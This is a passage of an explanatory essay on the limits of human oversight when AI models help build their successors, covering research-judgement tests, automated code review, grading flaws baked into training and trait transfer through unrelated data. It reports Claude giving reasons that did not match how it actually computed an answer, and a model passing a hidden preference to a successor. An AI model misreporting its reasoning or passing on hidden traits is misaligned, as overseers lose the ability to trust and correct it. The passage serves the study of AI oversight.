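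A model with a correct intuition and no argument would lose a debate to one with a wrong but plausible argument. Pressing the first model for reasons could make matters worse, since it might give reasons that had nothing to do with its judgement, much as Claude said it had carried the one when it had added the numbers another way. So the overseer has to give up some good advice or rely on the model's track record.

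Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model in April to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. An overseer who always followed Claude would therefore often have replaced a good decision with a worse one, and nobody knows beforehand whether the researcher has chosen well.

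A track record is most useful when similar questions come up often and the answers arrive soon, as with predicting whether a training run will crash. It is less useful for predicting whether a new model will behave well for years in situations that no earlier model has met.

### Errors that later models inherit

Most mistakes by overseers in this work are recoverable. If a reviewer approves code that brings down a website, users complain and engineers restore the previous version. An automated Claude reviewer that Anthropic ran over its old code caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had let all of those bugs through, but somebody found each of them later. A misread experiment may waste months, but another team can repeat it if the code and data still exist.

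An error that enters a model's training is much harder to undo. Suppose a reviewer doesn't notice that the program grading answers during training gives slightly higher marks to confident answers than to careful ones. Correcting the program later doesn't correct the model, because the preference is now spread through the model's weights. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the company would have to retrain the model, which is expensive, and that it might never detect the flaw.

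Before anyone notices a problem with a model, it may have written code or training data for its successor. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A person reading the lists would have found nothing about owls, but a second model trained on them named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The trait was passed on when both models had started from the same or very similar weights, but mostly not otherwise. Successive models from one company may or may not be similar enough for this to happen.

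Anthropic warns that the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Faster development leaves less time to prevent this. If a flaw takes six months to find, it may pass to one successor when new models appear every six months, but to three when they appear every two months. Using one model to write code and a copy of it to review the code adds another risk, because both are likely to miss the same things.

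An overseer with limited time should therefore spend less of it on code that engineers can restore in an afternoon and more on training data, grading programs and the tests that decide whether a model is ready. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal allows for this because it would let auditors choose contributions by importance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and where the computing power goes. Another useful measure would be the share of changes affecting training that someone has read and could explain. Companies can keep old models and full training records to go back to if they find a flaw, but they would still have to work out which generation it first entered.
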